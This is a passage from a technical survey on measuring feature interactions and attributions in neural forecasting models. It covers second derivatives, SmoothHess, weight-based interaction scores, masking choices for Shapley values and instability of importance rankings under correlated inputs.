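Take a network with one layer of hidden units. Unit k forms a weighted sum zₖ of the inputs and applies an activation function g to it, and the output is a weighted sum of the activations:

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ g(zₖ), where zₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢxᵢ + constant

A small change in xᵢ changes zₖ by wₖᵢ times as much, so the gradient is

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₖ vₖ wₖᵢ g′(zₖ)

The other inputs affect this only through g′(zₖ). Differentiating again, this time with respect to xⱼ, gives the mixed derivative:

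∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = Σₖ vₖ wₖᵢ wₖⱼ g″(zₖ)

A unit therefore contributes only if both inputs reach it, the output depends on it, and its activation function is curved at the current value of zₖ.

In the toy forecaster, the product 0.5cd equals 0.125(c + d)² − 0.125(c − d)², so computing it takes two squaring units. Each unit's contribution to the mixed derivative is its output weight times its input weights on c and d times the second derivative of the square, which is 2. The contributions are 0.125 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 0.25 and −0.125 × 1 × (−1) × 2 = 0.25, which add up to the correct mixed derivative of 0.5.

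LSTMs use the function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. If a unit's activation is h = tanh(z), its slope is 1 − h² and its second derivative is −2h(1 − h²). Both derivatives depend only on h, so the weights and the activations recorded for a window are enough to calculate the strength of every pairwise interaction without running the network again.

| Activation h | Second derivative |
|---|---|
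| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 0.58 | −0.77 (the largest in size) |
| 0.9 | −0.34 |
| 0.99 | −0.04 |

A tanh unit at 0.99 is almost fully active, but it contributes practically nothing because tanh is nearly flat there. Picking the most active units is therefore a poor way to look for interactions.

Units can also cancel. Consider

f = tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂)

at x₁ = 0.55 and x₂ = 0, where both activations are 0.5. The first unit contributes 1 × 1 × (−0.75) = −0.75. The second has a weight of −1 on x₂, so it contributes 1 × (−1) × (−0.75) = +0.75. The local interaction is zero, although both units are active and each combines the two inputs.

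But x₁ and x₂ do interact in this function. If x₂ rises to 0.55 as well, the activations become 0.8 and 0, and the mixed derivative is −0.58. A zero mixed derivative at one point therefore doesn't rule out an interaction elsewhere.

### More layers, and products

In a deeper network, a similar sum runs over the units u of every layer:

∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = Σᵤ (∂f/∂hᵤ) · g″(zᵤ) · (∂zᵤ/∂xᵢ) · (∂zᵤ/∂xⱼ)

Derivatives replace the weights because other units now lie between the inputs and a given unit, and between that unit and the output. Standard software can calculate the total without this formula, but the formula helps identify which units the interaction comes from.

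It still covers only weighted sums and functions of one input, as DeepLIFT's rules do. An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, and a transformer multiplies values by attention weights. Each product of two quantities p and q adds a term:

(∂f/∂(pq)) · (∂p/∂xᵢ · ∂q/∂xⱼ + ∂p/∂xⱼ · ∂q/∂xᵢ)

If a network computes the toy model's cd directly, this term is 0.5 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 0.5, which is the whole interaction, with no curved activation function involved. Applying the one-layer formula to an LSTM's hidden activations could therefore miss much of what the network does.

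### Networks made of straight pieces

ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its kink, z = 0, where it is undefined, so every term in the sum is zero for almost any input. But ReLU networks can still contain interactions. For two inputs that are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the second difference is 1. This interaction comes entirely from the kink, which the second derivative misses at any other point.

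One fix is to replace ReLU with the softplus function log(1 + e^(sz))/s, as Janizek and colleagues do for Integrated Hessians. Its second derivative peaks at s/4 when z = 0 and falls toward zero on either side, so units with inputs near zero contribute to the estimated interaction and the others contribute little.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, leave the units alone and smooth the output instead. They imagine replacing the network with its average over random noise around the input, and they calculate the mixed derivatives of that average. Averaging the network's own second derivatives would not work, since all of them are zero. Their solution uses gradients:

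1. Add random normal noise δ with variance σ² to every input.
2. Calculate the gradient at the noisy input.
3. Multiply the noise on input i by the gradient for input j, and divide by σ².
4. Average over many noisy copies, then average the entries for (i, j) and (j, i).

If the gradient for xⱼ tends to be higher when the noise raises xᵢ, the effect of xⱼ depends on xᵢ, and the average is positive. The method needs no change to the network. For a window of 336 cells, 1,000 noisy copies take 1,000 backward passes per predicted hour, which cover all 56,280 pairs. The number of copies needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

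The score depends strongly on the noise width σ. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 0, the score is 0.28/σ, which gives 0.28 for σ = 1 and 2.8 for σ = 0.1. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its noise width, just as an attribution is hard to interpret without its baseline.

Torop and colleagues tested both repairs on a network that had memorised the function Kx₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, where the quadrants meet, the equally weighted average of the four K values is 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at all but the smallest noise widths, whereas the softened network almost never did. Softening acts on each unit separately, and the combined effect on the output can be uneven.

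That test favours the kind of averaging that SmoothHess does. A fairer test used image classifiers and measured how well the gradient and second derivatives together predict the output near an image. SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 comparisons, although Torop and colleagues tried only three noise widths for it and more than a hundred settings for the softened activation. For the predicted class on one set of colour photographs, the mean squared error close to the image was 0.0010 with SmoothHess, 0.0021 with softened activations and 0.013 with a smoothed gradient alone.

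They also applied it to a time series, though not to a forecast. A convolutional network used recordings of whole breaths, which clinicians had rejected because of coughing, to estimate how much air a patient can breathe out in one second. In one patient who coughed early, the first half second interacted most strongly with the plateau that the cough had caused. In another, who did not cough in the first four seconds, the interactions were weaker and came later. This pattern is plausible, but it comes from only two patients. A comparison of two networks is more useful for forecasting because it shows that a network's design can limit which lags interact. The network with narrow convolution filters had interactions mainly between nearby times, while the one with wide filters had long-range interactions.

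### Looking only at the weights

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, proposed a method that needs no input data once the network is trained. Two inputs can interact only if they meet at some hidden unit, because anything that stays separate until the final sum is additive. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, scores a pair by how strongly it meets in the first layer:

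score(i, j) = Σₖ uₖ · min(|wₖᵢ|, |wₖⱼ|)

Here uₖ measures the unit's influence on the output. It is the product of the absolute weights of all later layers, and the output can never change more than uₖ times as fast as the unit's activation. The formula uses the smaller of the two input weights because a unit with a near-zero weight on one input can't do much to combine it with another. Tsang and colleagues tried six kinds of average of the two weights, and the minimum found the most true interactions.

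On ten artificial functions of ten inputs each, the method scored an interacting pair of inputs above a non-interacting pair with an average probability of 0.92. The average was 0.87 for a slower method that refits tree models with and without each interaction, and 0.76 for Friedman's H-squared.

However, the score cannot recognise cancellation, because it uses absolute values. Take

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

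The first term equals x₁ + x₂ when the sum is positive, the second equals it when the sum is negative, and each is zero otherwise. The function is therefore x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, but each unit adds 1 to the score, for a total of 2. SmoothHess gives zero because both gradients are 1 regardless of the noise. Softened activations also give exactly zero because the two bumps cancel.

The earlier tanh function also scores 2, but its inputs do interact, so we can't tell from a score of 2 whether a pair interacts.

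This false positive could easily arise in practice. A ReLU unit responds on only one side of its kink, so a network may well use two units in this way to represent a linear effect across both high and low values. Forecasting models depend heavily and roughly linearly on recent lags, so neighbouring lags would be likely to show false interactions.

Tsang and colleagues try to keep single-input effects from showing up as interactions. They train a small separate network for each input alongside the main network, and penalise large weights in the main network so that additive effects move out of it. This raised the score from 0.85 to 0.996 on one test function, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another because the separate networks approximated a true three-way interaction with three parabolas.

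In one of their real data sets, which resembles a demand forecasting problem, the network predicted hourly bike hire from 12 inputs describing the weather and the season. A model built from single-input effects plus the 12 top-ranked interactions closed 98.8% of the accuracy gap between a purely additive model and the full network. Those interactions involved 4.7 inputs on average, so a list of pairs might have described the network poorly.

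Neural Interaction Detection cannot be used on most current forecasters. Janizek and colleagues point out that it applies only to plain feed-forward networks, not to those with convolutions, recurrent units or attention.

### Changing one input and watching another's attribution

Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018) describe a more flexible approach, Deep Feature Interaction Maps, in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*. The method calculates the attributions for an input, changes one feature, and calculates them again. The change in another feature's attribution is its interaction with the changed feature. This takes one backward pass for the original input and one for each changed feature, so a window of 336 cells needs 337 passes, far fewer than the number of pairs.

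The estimated interaction depends on the attribution method used to compute it. In the toy forecaster, gradient times input gives temperature a score of 1.0 on a working day. Setting the working-day flag to 0 lowers that score to 0, so the interaction is 1.0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives temperature a score of 0.5, which also falls to 0, so the interaction is 0.5.

The estimated interaction can also depend on which of the two features is removed, as in the measure of Baniecki and colleagues. Suppose the joint term is 0.25c²d, where c is the temperature deviation and d is the flag, and the attribution is the gradient times the input. Switching the flag off then lowers temperature's score by 2.0, while setting the temperature deviation to zero lowers the flag's score by 1.0.

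Greenside and colleagues checked the method on 60,000 artificial DNA sequences in which they had planted short patterns. The network had to recognise sequences containing both of two particular patterns, and it made no errors on held-out sequences. Only pairs of those two patterns had high interaction scores, and two randomly placed decoy patterns did not interact with anything. In a network trained on real DNA, two patterns whose proteins are known to bind together interacted most when they were within 20 letters of each other, and sometimes at distances of up to 70. The lags in a forecasting model could be studied in the same way.

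The method suits DNA because each position has only four possible letters. Janizek and colleagues regard it as limited to inputs with a few discrete values. A holiday flag is such an input, but load and temperature are continuous, so the analyst must choose a replacement value, which brings back the problem of the baseline.

In their KnowIt toolkit, Theunissen and colleagues define interaction in almost the same words, as the effect of one feature's value on another's attribution. The toolkit calculates DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients scores, which users can combine to study interactions.

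Checking whether one input affects another's attribution should involve editing the input, not just comparing recorded windows. For example, the two load terms of the toy forecaster, taken on their own, are 0.6a + 0.3b. With a zero baseline, the attribution of a is 0.6a, so changing b alone does not affect it. Across a year of recorded windows, however, this attribution will be higher when b is higher, which looks like an interaction but happens because the two loads rise and fall together.

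### Active together or acting jointly

The same confusion can arise with hidden units. Two units are active together if they tend to respond to the same windows, whereas they act jointly if the effect of one on the output depends on the other. In the one-hidden-layer network above, no two units act jointly, however closely their activations are correlated, because the output adds up their contributions. A correlation between recorded activations therefore doesn't show whether two units act jointly.

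The clearest recent evidence comes from language models, not forecasting models. Researchers often study language models with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features chosen from a large dictionary. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) adds terms for pairs and triples of features to this sum. In one example, features for stars and coffee together produce Starbucks, whose meaning isn't a mixture of the two.

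In GPT-2 Small, the strength of each learned pair term had a correlation of 0.06 with how often the two features were active on the same piece of text. The covariance of the features' activations, another possible measure of interaction, had a correlation of 0.82 with the same count, so it mostly shows which features occur together. However, when another language model rated 70,000 of the learned pairs, it found a clear combined meaning in only 12%. The learned terms also describe how features combine to rebuild a layer's activations, which may differ from how they combine in the model's output.

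Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed many different subsets of each text's 16 most active features and directly measured how the language model's output changed. They then predicted the effects of new subsets by adding up single-feature effects. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.978 over 18 combinations of model and task, and including pairs raised it to 0.996. Features active at the same time therefore had mostly additive effects, with a small but consistent contribution from pairs. Pairs mattered more in an experiment that steered a model by adding combinations of features, where including them raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

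Ma and colleagues also found that the amount of interaction depends on what is treated as a unit. When they described the same part of the activations using randomly rotated directions, the additive prediction usually became worse, and in one case the share of variation it missed rose from 2% to 12%. A forecasting model's individual hidden units may likewise be a poor choice of unit, since two of them may seem to interact only because each carries parts of several simpler signals.

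*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) combines weights with activations. Its score for two features that feed into the same neuron is the size of the weaker feature's contribution to the neuron's input, multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights. This resembles Neural Interaction Detection, except that the score is zero if either feature is inactive for the current text. But the score comes from an upper bound on the error of ignoring the weaker feature, and the bound does not account for cancellation, so it would also report an interaction for the pair of ReLU units that compute x₁ + x₂.

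### What lags and covariates can do to each other

In a forecaster, a lag-by-covariate interaction means that a past value counts for more or less depending on a covariate. Suppose y is yesterday's load, q is 1 if yesterday was a holiday, and the forecast contains the term

(0.6 − 0.4q) · y

Each unit of yesterday's load then adds 0.6 to the forecast after an ordinary day and 0.2 after a holiday, so the mixed derivative is −0.4.

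Hertel and colleagues found that the holiday flag raised Chronos-2's forecast for 2 May, offsetting the low load of the previous day. This could be explained by an interaction term like this one, which would give less weight to an unusual day, or by a fixed amount added after every holiday. The two would produce different forecasts after a holiday with unusually high load, but single-input scores for 2 May cannot distinguish them.

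In a lag-by-lag interaction, the effect of one past value on the forecast depends on another past value. For example, the load an hour ago might matter less when the load at the same time yesterday was near its peak. LSTMs and transformers multiply quantities computed from the window, so interactions between lags are part of their design. DLinear has no such interactions because it is linear.

Few studies seem to have measured such interactions in recurrent or transformer forecasters. Zhao and colleagues list earlier time-series methods, which score whole series, groups of cells or single cells. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) gives one Shapley value to each past return and one to each past volume when explaining forecasts of market returns and trading volume. These values cannot show whether the effect of a large trade depends on the latest price movement. *Deep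 Coupling Network For Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2024) instead builds explicit combinations of values into the forecaster.

SmoothHess and Integrated Hessians can be applied to deep forecasting models because they need only derivatives, which can be computed for LSTMs and transformers. But most of the evidence that these methods work comes from images, text, tables and DNA, so they may not be as reliable on overlapping windows of autocorrelated data.

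### A forecaster that reports its own coefficients

Barić and Horvatić (2026), in *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems*, avoid explaining a finished model by building one whose workings are visible. Their forecaster, DCIts, predicts the next value of each series as a weighted sum of the cells in the window:

forecast = Σ over cells of coefficient(window) × value

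A neural network calculates new coefficients for each window. Its Focuser scores each cell's relevance between 0 and 1, and its Modeler assigns the cell a positive or negative strength. The cell's coefficient is the product of the two.

Barić and Horvatić tested DCIts on eight artificial data sets with known equations, against IMV-LSTM, an LSTM designed to be interpretable. The errors are mean squared errors in thousandths:

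| Data set | DCIts | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Constants plus noise | 2.98 | 2.91 |
| 2. Each series follows its own past | 0.76 | 1.81 |
| 3. The same, nonlinear | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 4. Two series follow each other | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 5. All series follow the first | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 6. The same, nonlinear | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| 7. Mixed positive and negative effects | 3.10 | 5.14 |
| 8. One series switches the equations of others | 25.5 | 258 |

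DCIts was more accurate on seven of the eight. It also recovered the equations well. In the second data set, each series depends on its own values three and seven steps earlier with coefficients of 0.5, and for one series DCIts estimated them as 0.499 and 0.501. To reduce the effect of random variation in training, Barić and Horvatić trained the model five times and kept only coefficients that were large compared with their variation between runs. They did not test it on real data or against current leading forecasters.

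Barić and Horvatić use "interactions" mostly to mean effects of one series on another at a given lag, which are first-order effects in the sense used here. The extended version of DCIts adds squares and cubes of single cells but no products of two cells. The model can still represent second-order interactions because its coefficients depend on the window, but no single number measures them.

The eighth data set has such an interaction. If the first series was above 0.5 five steps ago, the second series equals 0.8 times that value. Otherwise, the second series equals two thirds of the fourth series two steps ago. So the effect of the fourth series depends on the first. DCIts found both equations, with coefficients of 0.796 and 0.666. Each coefficient was close to zero when the other equation applied. Averaging the coefficients over all windows would have given values that match neither equation.

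Barić and Horvatić could sort the coefficients by the first series at lag 5 because they had written the equations. An analyst with real data would see two clusters of coefficients and have to search for the series and lag that separate them.

A coefficient can also understate a series' influence. When the first series is low, its own coefficient is close to zero, even though its low value is why the fourth series matters. This can also happen with the toy forecaster. DCIts could represent 0.5cd by giving c the coefficient 0.5d and d the coefficient 0, or the other way round, or by splitting the product equally between them. Barić and Horvatić are right that the model uses its coefficients to calculate the forecast, but other coefficients could have produced the same forecast.

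Something like this may have happened in the one place where DCIts recovered the wrong equation. The first series switches between constant levels of 0.2 and 0.7. At the higher level, DCIts kept the constant at 0.196 and put a coefficient of 0.49 on the series' previous value, which the true equation does not use. While a series stays at one level, its previous value can replace a constant.

This eighth data set would make a good test for the pairwise measures, since the interaction and its lags are known. One could train an ordinary LSTM on it and see which measures detect the pair. The mixed derivative would probably do badly, because the first series is at exactly 0.2 or 0.7 in about 70% of time steps, and a model that has learned a sharp switch at 0.5 is flat around both values. SmoothHess would need noise wide enough to cross the threshold. A second difference that compares 0.2 with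 0.7 should detect the full change in the fourth series' coefficient, from two thirds to zero.

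## Inputs that are correlated with one another

Attribution methods usually change some inputs and leave the others as they are, but real inputs usually change together. If last hour's load had been lower, the load an hour earlier would probably have been lower too. Correlation makes it unclear how to divide credit for information that two inputs share, and whether the model's output for the altered inputs is meaningful. It also lets equally accurate models rely on different inputs, so retraining a model may change its ranking of inputs.

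### Two copies of one signal

Zhao and colleagues tested how attribution methods treat duplicated information. They generated eight artificial series. Two were equally noisy copies of a hidden signal that drove the target, and the other six were noise. The joint value of the pair is the rise in an LSTM's squared error when one masks both copies. The table shows how much of that joint value two methods credited to the pair, averaged over ten training runs:

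| Correlation between the copies | Removing one cell at a time | Shapley values over cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 104% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 109% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 72% |

A simple forecaster shows where the 50% comes from. Suppose the target and both copies equal s, and the forecast is the average of the copies. Replacing one copy with its mean of zero halves the forecast, so the squared error is (s/2)² = s²/4. Replacing both gives an error of s². Each copy therefore scores a quarter of the joint value, and the two scores add up to half of it. For a linear forecaster fitted by least squares, this share is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the copies. The formula gives 51%, 56% and 83% for the three rows, so the LSTM behaved much like a linear model except in the middle row.

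In the Shapley calculation, restoring the first copy to a fully masked window cuts the error from s² to s²/4, which is three quarters of the joint value. Restoring the second copy adds the remaining quarter. Averaging over both orders gives each copy one half, so the pair gets 100%. The measured 104% is well within the variation between runs (standard deviation 8 points). At a correlation of 0.20, the standard deviations were 32 and 47 points, so the difference between the two methods in that row can't be distinguished from variation between runs.

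Zhao and colleagues then repeated the calculation with the eight whole series as players instead of single cells. The pair's scores now added up to 347% of its joint value. Sampling error can't explain this, because they evaluated all 256 subsets of the eight players. The share can exceed 100% because the joint value measures the effect of masking the pair while the six noise series are present, whereas Shapley values also cover subsets in which some of the noise series are missing. Completeness fixes only the total over all eight series. If masking the noise series as well makes no further difference to the error, their scores must add up to −247% of the pair's joint value.

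Zhao and colleagues name two possible causes but don't separate their effects. The subsets differ from those in the cell calculation, and removing the entire history of one copy while keeping the other gives the LSTM a window unlike anything in its training data. Although the copies were equally informative, the whole-series scores also divided the credit unevenly between them, with a ratio that averaged 1.6 and varied widely between training runs.

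All of these figures describe a fixed model that cannot adapt to a missing input. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead defines importance by how well the best possible model could predict from each set of inputs. For two copies with a correlation of 0.98, that changes the numbers a great deal:

| | Each copy's share of the joint value |
|---|---|
| Used alone | 99% |
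| Added after the other copy | 1% |
| Shapley value | 50% |

Masking one copy in a fixed linear model reduces the joint value by about 25%, but dropping it and refitting the model reduces the value by 1%. An engineer deciding whether a second thermometer is worth maintaining needs the 1% figure, but for predicting how much worse today's forecaster would do if the thermometer failed, something closer to 25% is appropriate.

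### Windows that never occur

Suppose the loads in the last hour and the hour before have a correlation of 0.95, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If last hour's load is 2, the expected load for the hour before is 1.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Masking the earlier load with the training mean sets it to 0, about six of these smaller standard deviations below 1.9. The result is an off-manifold input, a combination of values that almost never occurs in the data. The forecaster still returns a number for it, but that number may be unreliable because the model saw almost no such inputs in training.

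There are two main ways to fill in a missing value:

- **Marginal masking** draws it from the data without regard to the inputs that remain. Filling in the training mean is a common shortcut. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the mean with actual draws, the average position of the attribution moved by at most 1.4 time steps.
- **Conditional masking** draws it from the values that occur together with the inputs that remain. In the example, it would fill in something near 1.9.

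A variant of marginal masking draws each missing input separately, which also breaks the correlations among the missing inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this worsens the off-manifold problem, but the analysts in its study rated that variant the clearest.

Marginal and conditional masking agree only when the inputs are independent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. To see how far apart they can be, take the two similar forecasters from earlier, one with a weight of 0.6 on last hour's load alone and the other with 0.3 on each of the last two loads. If the loads are 2 and 1.9 and follow a normal distribution, the Shapley values are:

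| Forecaster | Masking | Last hour | Hour before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on last hour | Marginal | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.6 on last hour | Conditional | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 on each | Marginal | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 on each | Conditional | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The 0.54 is attributed to the load from the hour before last, which the first forecaster does not use. If only that load is known, conditional masking fills in last hour's load as 0.95 × 1.9 = 1.805, and the forecast rises from 0 to 0.6 × 1.805 = 1.08. If last hour's load is known, adding the earlier load doesn't change the forecast. The average of these two changes is 0.54.

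Marginal masking clearly shows that the two forecasters are different functions. Conditional masking gives them almost the same scores because they behave almost identically on real data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls marginal masking "true to the model" and conditional masking "true to the data", using labels from a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues.

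### The case for each kind of masking

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal masking in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In their example, the model f = x₁ ignores a second input, x₂, that always equals x₁. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional masking assigns 0.25 to each input, while marginal masking assigns the whole 0.5 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. An input can therefore get a positive score under conditional masking even if the model ignores it.

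Their argument separates a quantity in the world from the number that somebody feeds into a program. Nobody can lower last hour's load without consequences for other loads, but anyone can type a different number into the forecaster. The numbers fed in are the causes of the program's output. Setting some of them, the set T, leaves the rest with their usual distribution, so

E[output | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

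where "do" means setting the inputs to those values instead of merely observing them. The right-hand side is exactly what marginal masking calculates. No knowledge of causes in the world is necessary, only the fact that the inputs determine the output. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, had proposed conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right quantity all along, and they warn against "improving" it.

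The case for conditional masking starts from the off-manifold windows that marginal masking creates. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland object that marginal masking evaluates a model on inputs that never occur in the data and can give implausibly large scores to strongly correlated inputs. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the right choice depends on the question. Conditional masking is appropriate for finding which inputs carry information about the prediction in data like those the model will be used on, and for that question running the model on impossible windows is a real drawback.

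That seems the best way to settle the dispute, since the two sides are mostly answering different questions. But conditional masking has a practical weakness. It requires estimating how every set of missing cells depends on every set of remaining ones, and a poor estimate can also produce unrealistic windows. Zhao and colleagues used a joint normal distribution for this. On the oil temperature data, it reconstructed the missing cells worse than training averages did in 22 of 72 checks, although this never happened on the other two data sets.

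Time-series foundation models can partly avoid this problem. When Hertel and colleagues withheld inputs from Chronos-2, the model could still forecast from the rest, so it did something like conditional masking without a separate imputer. The scores should therefore have a similar weakness. Withheld inputs can appear unimportant when others replace them, and an input can be scored as important because it stands in for another.

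### Two models that agree on all real data

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that the usual methods cannot explain forecasters properly when the inputs are autocorrelated. It uses windows of two values, the older x₁ and the newer x₂, and three models:

f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The first two receive data in which x₂ equals δx₁ plus noise. The first ignores the older value, and the second has a direct effect from it. For the third, x₂ equals δx₁ exactly and always. The bracket is then zero in every real window, so f₃ returns the same forecasts as f₁. The paper therefore holds that x₁ should score zero under f₁ and f₃ and more than zero under f₂. It measured these average scores for x₁:

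| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients correctly distinguish f₁ from f₂. But both give x₁ a nonzero score under f₃, where x₁ has no effect on any forecast the model makes on such data.

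For example, let β = 0.6, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, and take the window x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1. Both f₁ and f₃ forecast 0.6. With a zero baseline, x₂ scores 0.6 and x₁ scores 0 under f₁. Since f₃ equals 1.1x₂ − 0.25x₁, x₂ scores 1.1 and x₁ scores −0.5 under f₃. If γ were 50, those scores would be 50.6 and −50, and the forecast would still be 0.6. Marginal masking can therefore produce the implausibly large scores that Aas and colleagues object to.

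These scores correctly describe the function f₃, which has a coefficient of −0.25 on x₁. If a meter failed and x₁ arrived as 0, f₃ would forecast 1.1, while f₁ would still forecast 0.6. But the scores are misleading as a summary of what matters in ordinary operation.

The paper also claims to prove that SHAP fails on f₁ with either marginal or conditional masking. The claim is right only for conditional masking, where a load the model doesn't read got 0.54. The proof calculates how the expected forecast changes when one learns x₁, which is a conditional expectation, so it doesn't cover marginal masking. The paper's own experiment also contradicts the broader claim, since Kernel SHAP scored exactly 0.00 on f₁.

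The paper regards FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as the most promising starting point. FIT and WinIT replace a value with one drawn from a learned model of plausible values, while Dynamask replaces values with a blurred version of the series. But FIT and WinIT gave x₁ a score of zero under all three models, including f₂, where it has a direct effect, so a method that always returned zero would have done equally well. The paper counts Dynamask's score of 0.01 under f₂ as a correct detection, but it counts the same score from another method, TS-MULE, under f₁ as an error. The three models show that off-manifold scores are a real problem, but not yet that any method solves it.

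### A criterion that leaves no edges

The paper's alternative is to draw a graph with an edge from an input to the forecast only if the input carries information about the forecast once all the other inputs are known. An acceptable score must then be the same for any two models that agree on all real data, and it must be zero for any input without an edge.

These conditions fail on the paper's own example. When x₂ always equals δx₁, knowing x₂ determines the forecast, so x₁ has no edge, as the paper says. But δ isn't zero, so knowing x₁ also determines x₂ and therefore the forecast. By the same definition, x₂ has no edge either, although the paper's diagram gives it one. The graph then has no edges, even though the forecast depends only on these two inputs. Any score that meets the second condition must be zero for both inputs, so the scores can't add up to the difference between the forecast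 and its baseline.

The model βδx₁, which uses only the older value, also agrees with f₁ on every real window. The first condition therefore requires both models to get the same scores, so we cannot use the scores to determine which value a model uses.

With some noise in x₂, the definition works as intended and gives f₁ its edge from x₂. But f₁ and f₃ then no longer agree on real data, because the term x₂ − δx₁ measures how far the newest value departs from the prediction based on the older one. Such differences are useful in forecasting. For example, adding the latest change to the latest value gives x₂ + (x₂ − x₁) = 2x₂ − x₁. The older value has a negative weight here because the model extrapolates a trend, so a negative score for an older lag does not by itself indicate an off-manifold artefact.

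### No ranking can match models that disagree

In the exact case, nothing in the data determines γ. Two training runs could end with different values and identical errors, and Integrated Gradients would then score x₁ differently in each. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether a ranking of inputs can avoid this kind of dependence on the training run. They want a ranking to have three properties:

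- **Faithful:** it places input j above input k whenever j has the higher score in the model being explained.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** it decides the order of every pair, without ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores adding up.

If equally good models score two inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose model A gives input j the higher score and model B gives input k the higher score. A complete ranking must place one of the inputs first, say j. If the ranking is stable, it also places j first for model B, but a ranking faithful to B must place k first. Starting with k leads to the same contradiction with model A.

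The theorem does not depend on the kind of model or the attribution method, and Caraker and colleagues checked it by computer in the proof language Lean. However, it comes close to restating its premise. In an appendix comparing it with Arrow's theorem on voting, they concede that a fixed ranking trivially cannot agree with models that disagree. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often good models disagree.

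They must disagree when two inputs are statistically interchangeable. Take a forecaster that reads two equally good thermometers on the same roof and relies more on the first. Swapping the two wires gives a forecaster with the same expected accuracy that relies more on the second. Neighbouring lags are not interchangeable in this way, since the last hour usually says more about the next one than the hour before does. For such pairs, the share of retrained models that reverse the usual order is approximately

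Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the average difference between the two scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across training runs. If Δ equals σ, about 16% of models reverse the order. If it is twice σ, about 2% do.

Correlation alone is not enough to make the importance ranking of two inputs unstable. In a data set of breast tumour measurements, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped in only 2%, because one input was clearly more important. In Lending Club loan data, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, including one with a correlation of 0.86.

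### Results for particular kinds of model

Caraker and colleagues also derive how unequal the scores of two interchangeable inputs should be, which does depend on the model. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, so whichever input the first tree picks absorbs most of the shared signal. They predict that the ratio between the two scores is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the inputs, or 5.3 when ρ is 0.9. In their tests at that correlation, the trees split on the favoured input only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as on the others, depending on tree depth, so the formula is at best a rough guide.

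The lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, keeps one input from a correlated group and drops the rest, which makes the ratio infinite. In a random forest, which trains its trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. There is no such formula for neural networks, including LSTMs and transformers. Only the general theorem is available for them, and it can't be used to predict how large the problem will be.

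Conditional masking makes the differences smaller but doesn't prevent reversals. For the forecaster that reads only last hour's load, conditional Shapley values averaged over many windows give that hour about 1.2 times the score of the hour before it. The order reverses for a forecaster that reads only the earlier hour. Caraker and colleagues prove that the same impossibility result applies to conditional scores when two inputs have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. Their experiment on this point is less useful because it used the SHAP software's "interventional" setting, which means marginal masking.

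### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets to see how common the problem is. They trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each and looked for input pairs with a correlation above 0.5 whose order differed in more than 10% of the models. They found at least one such pair in 52 data sets (68%). The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more.

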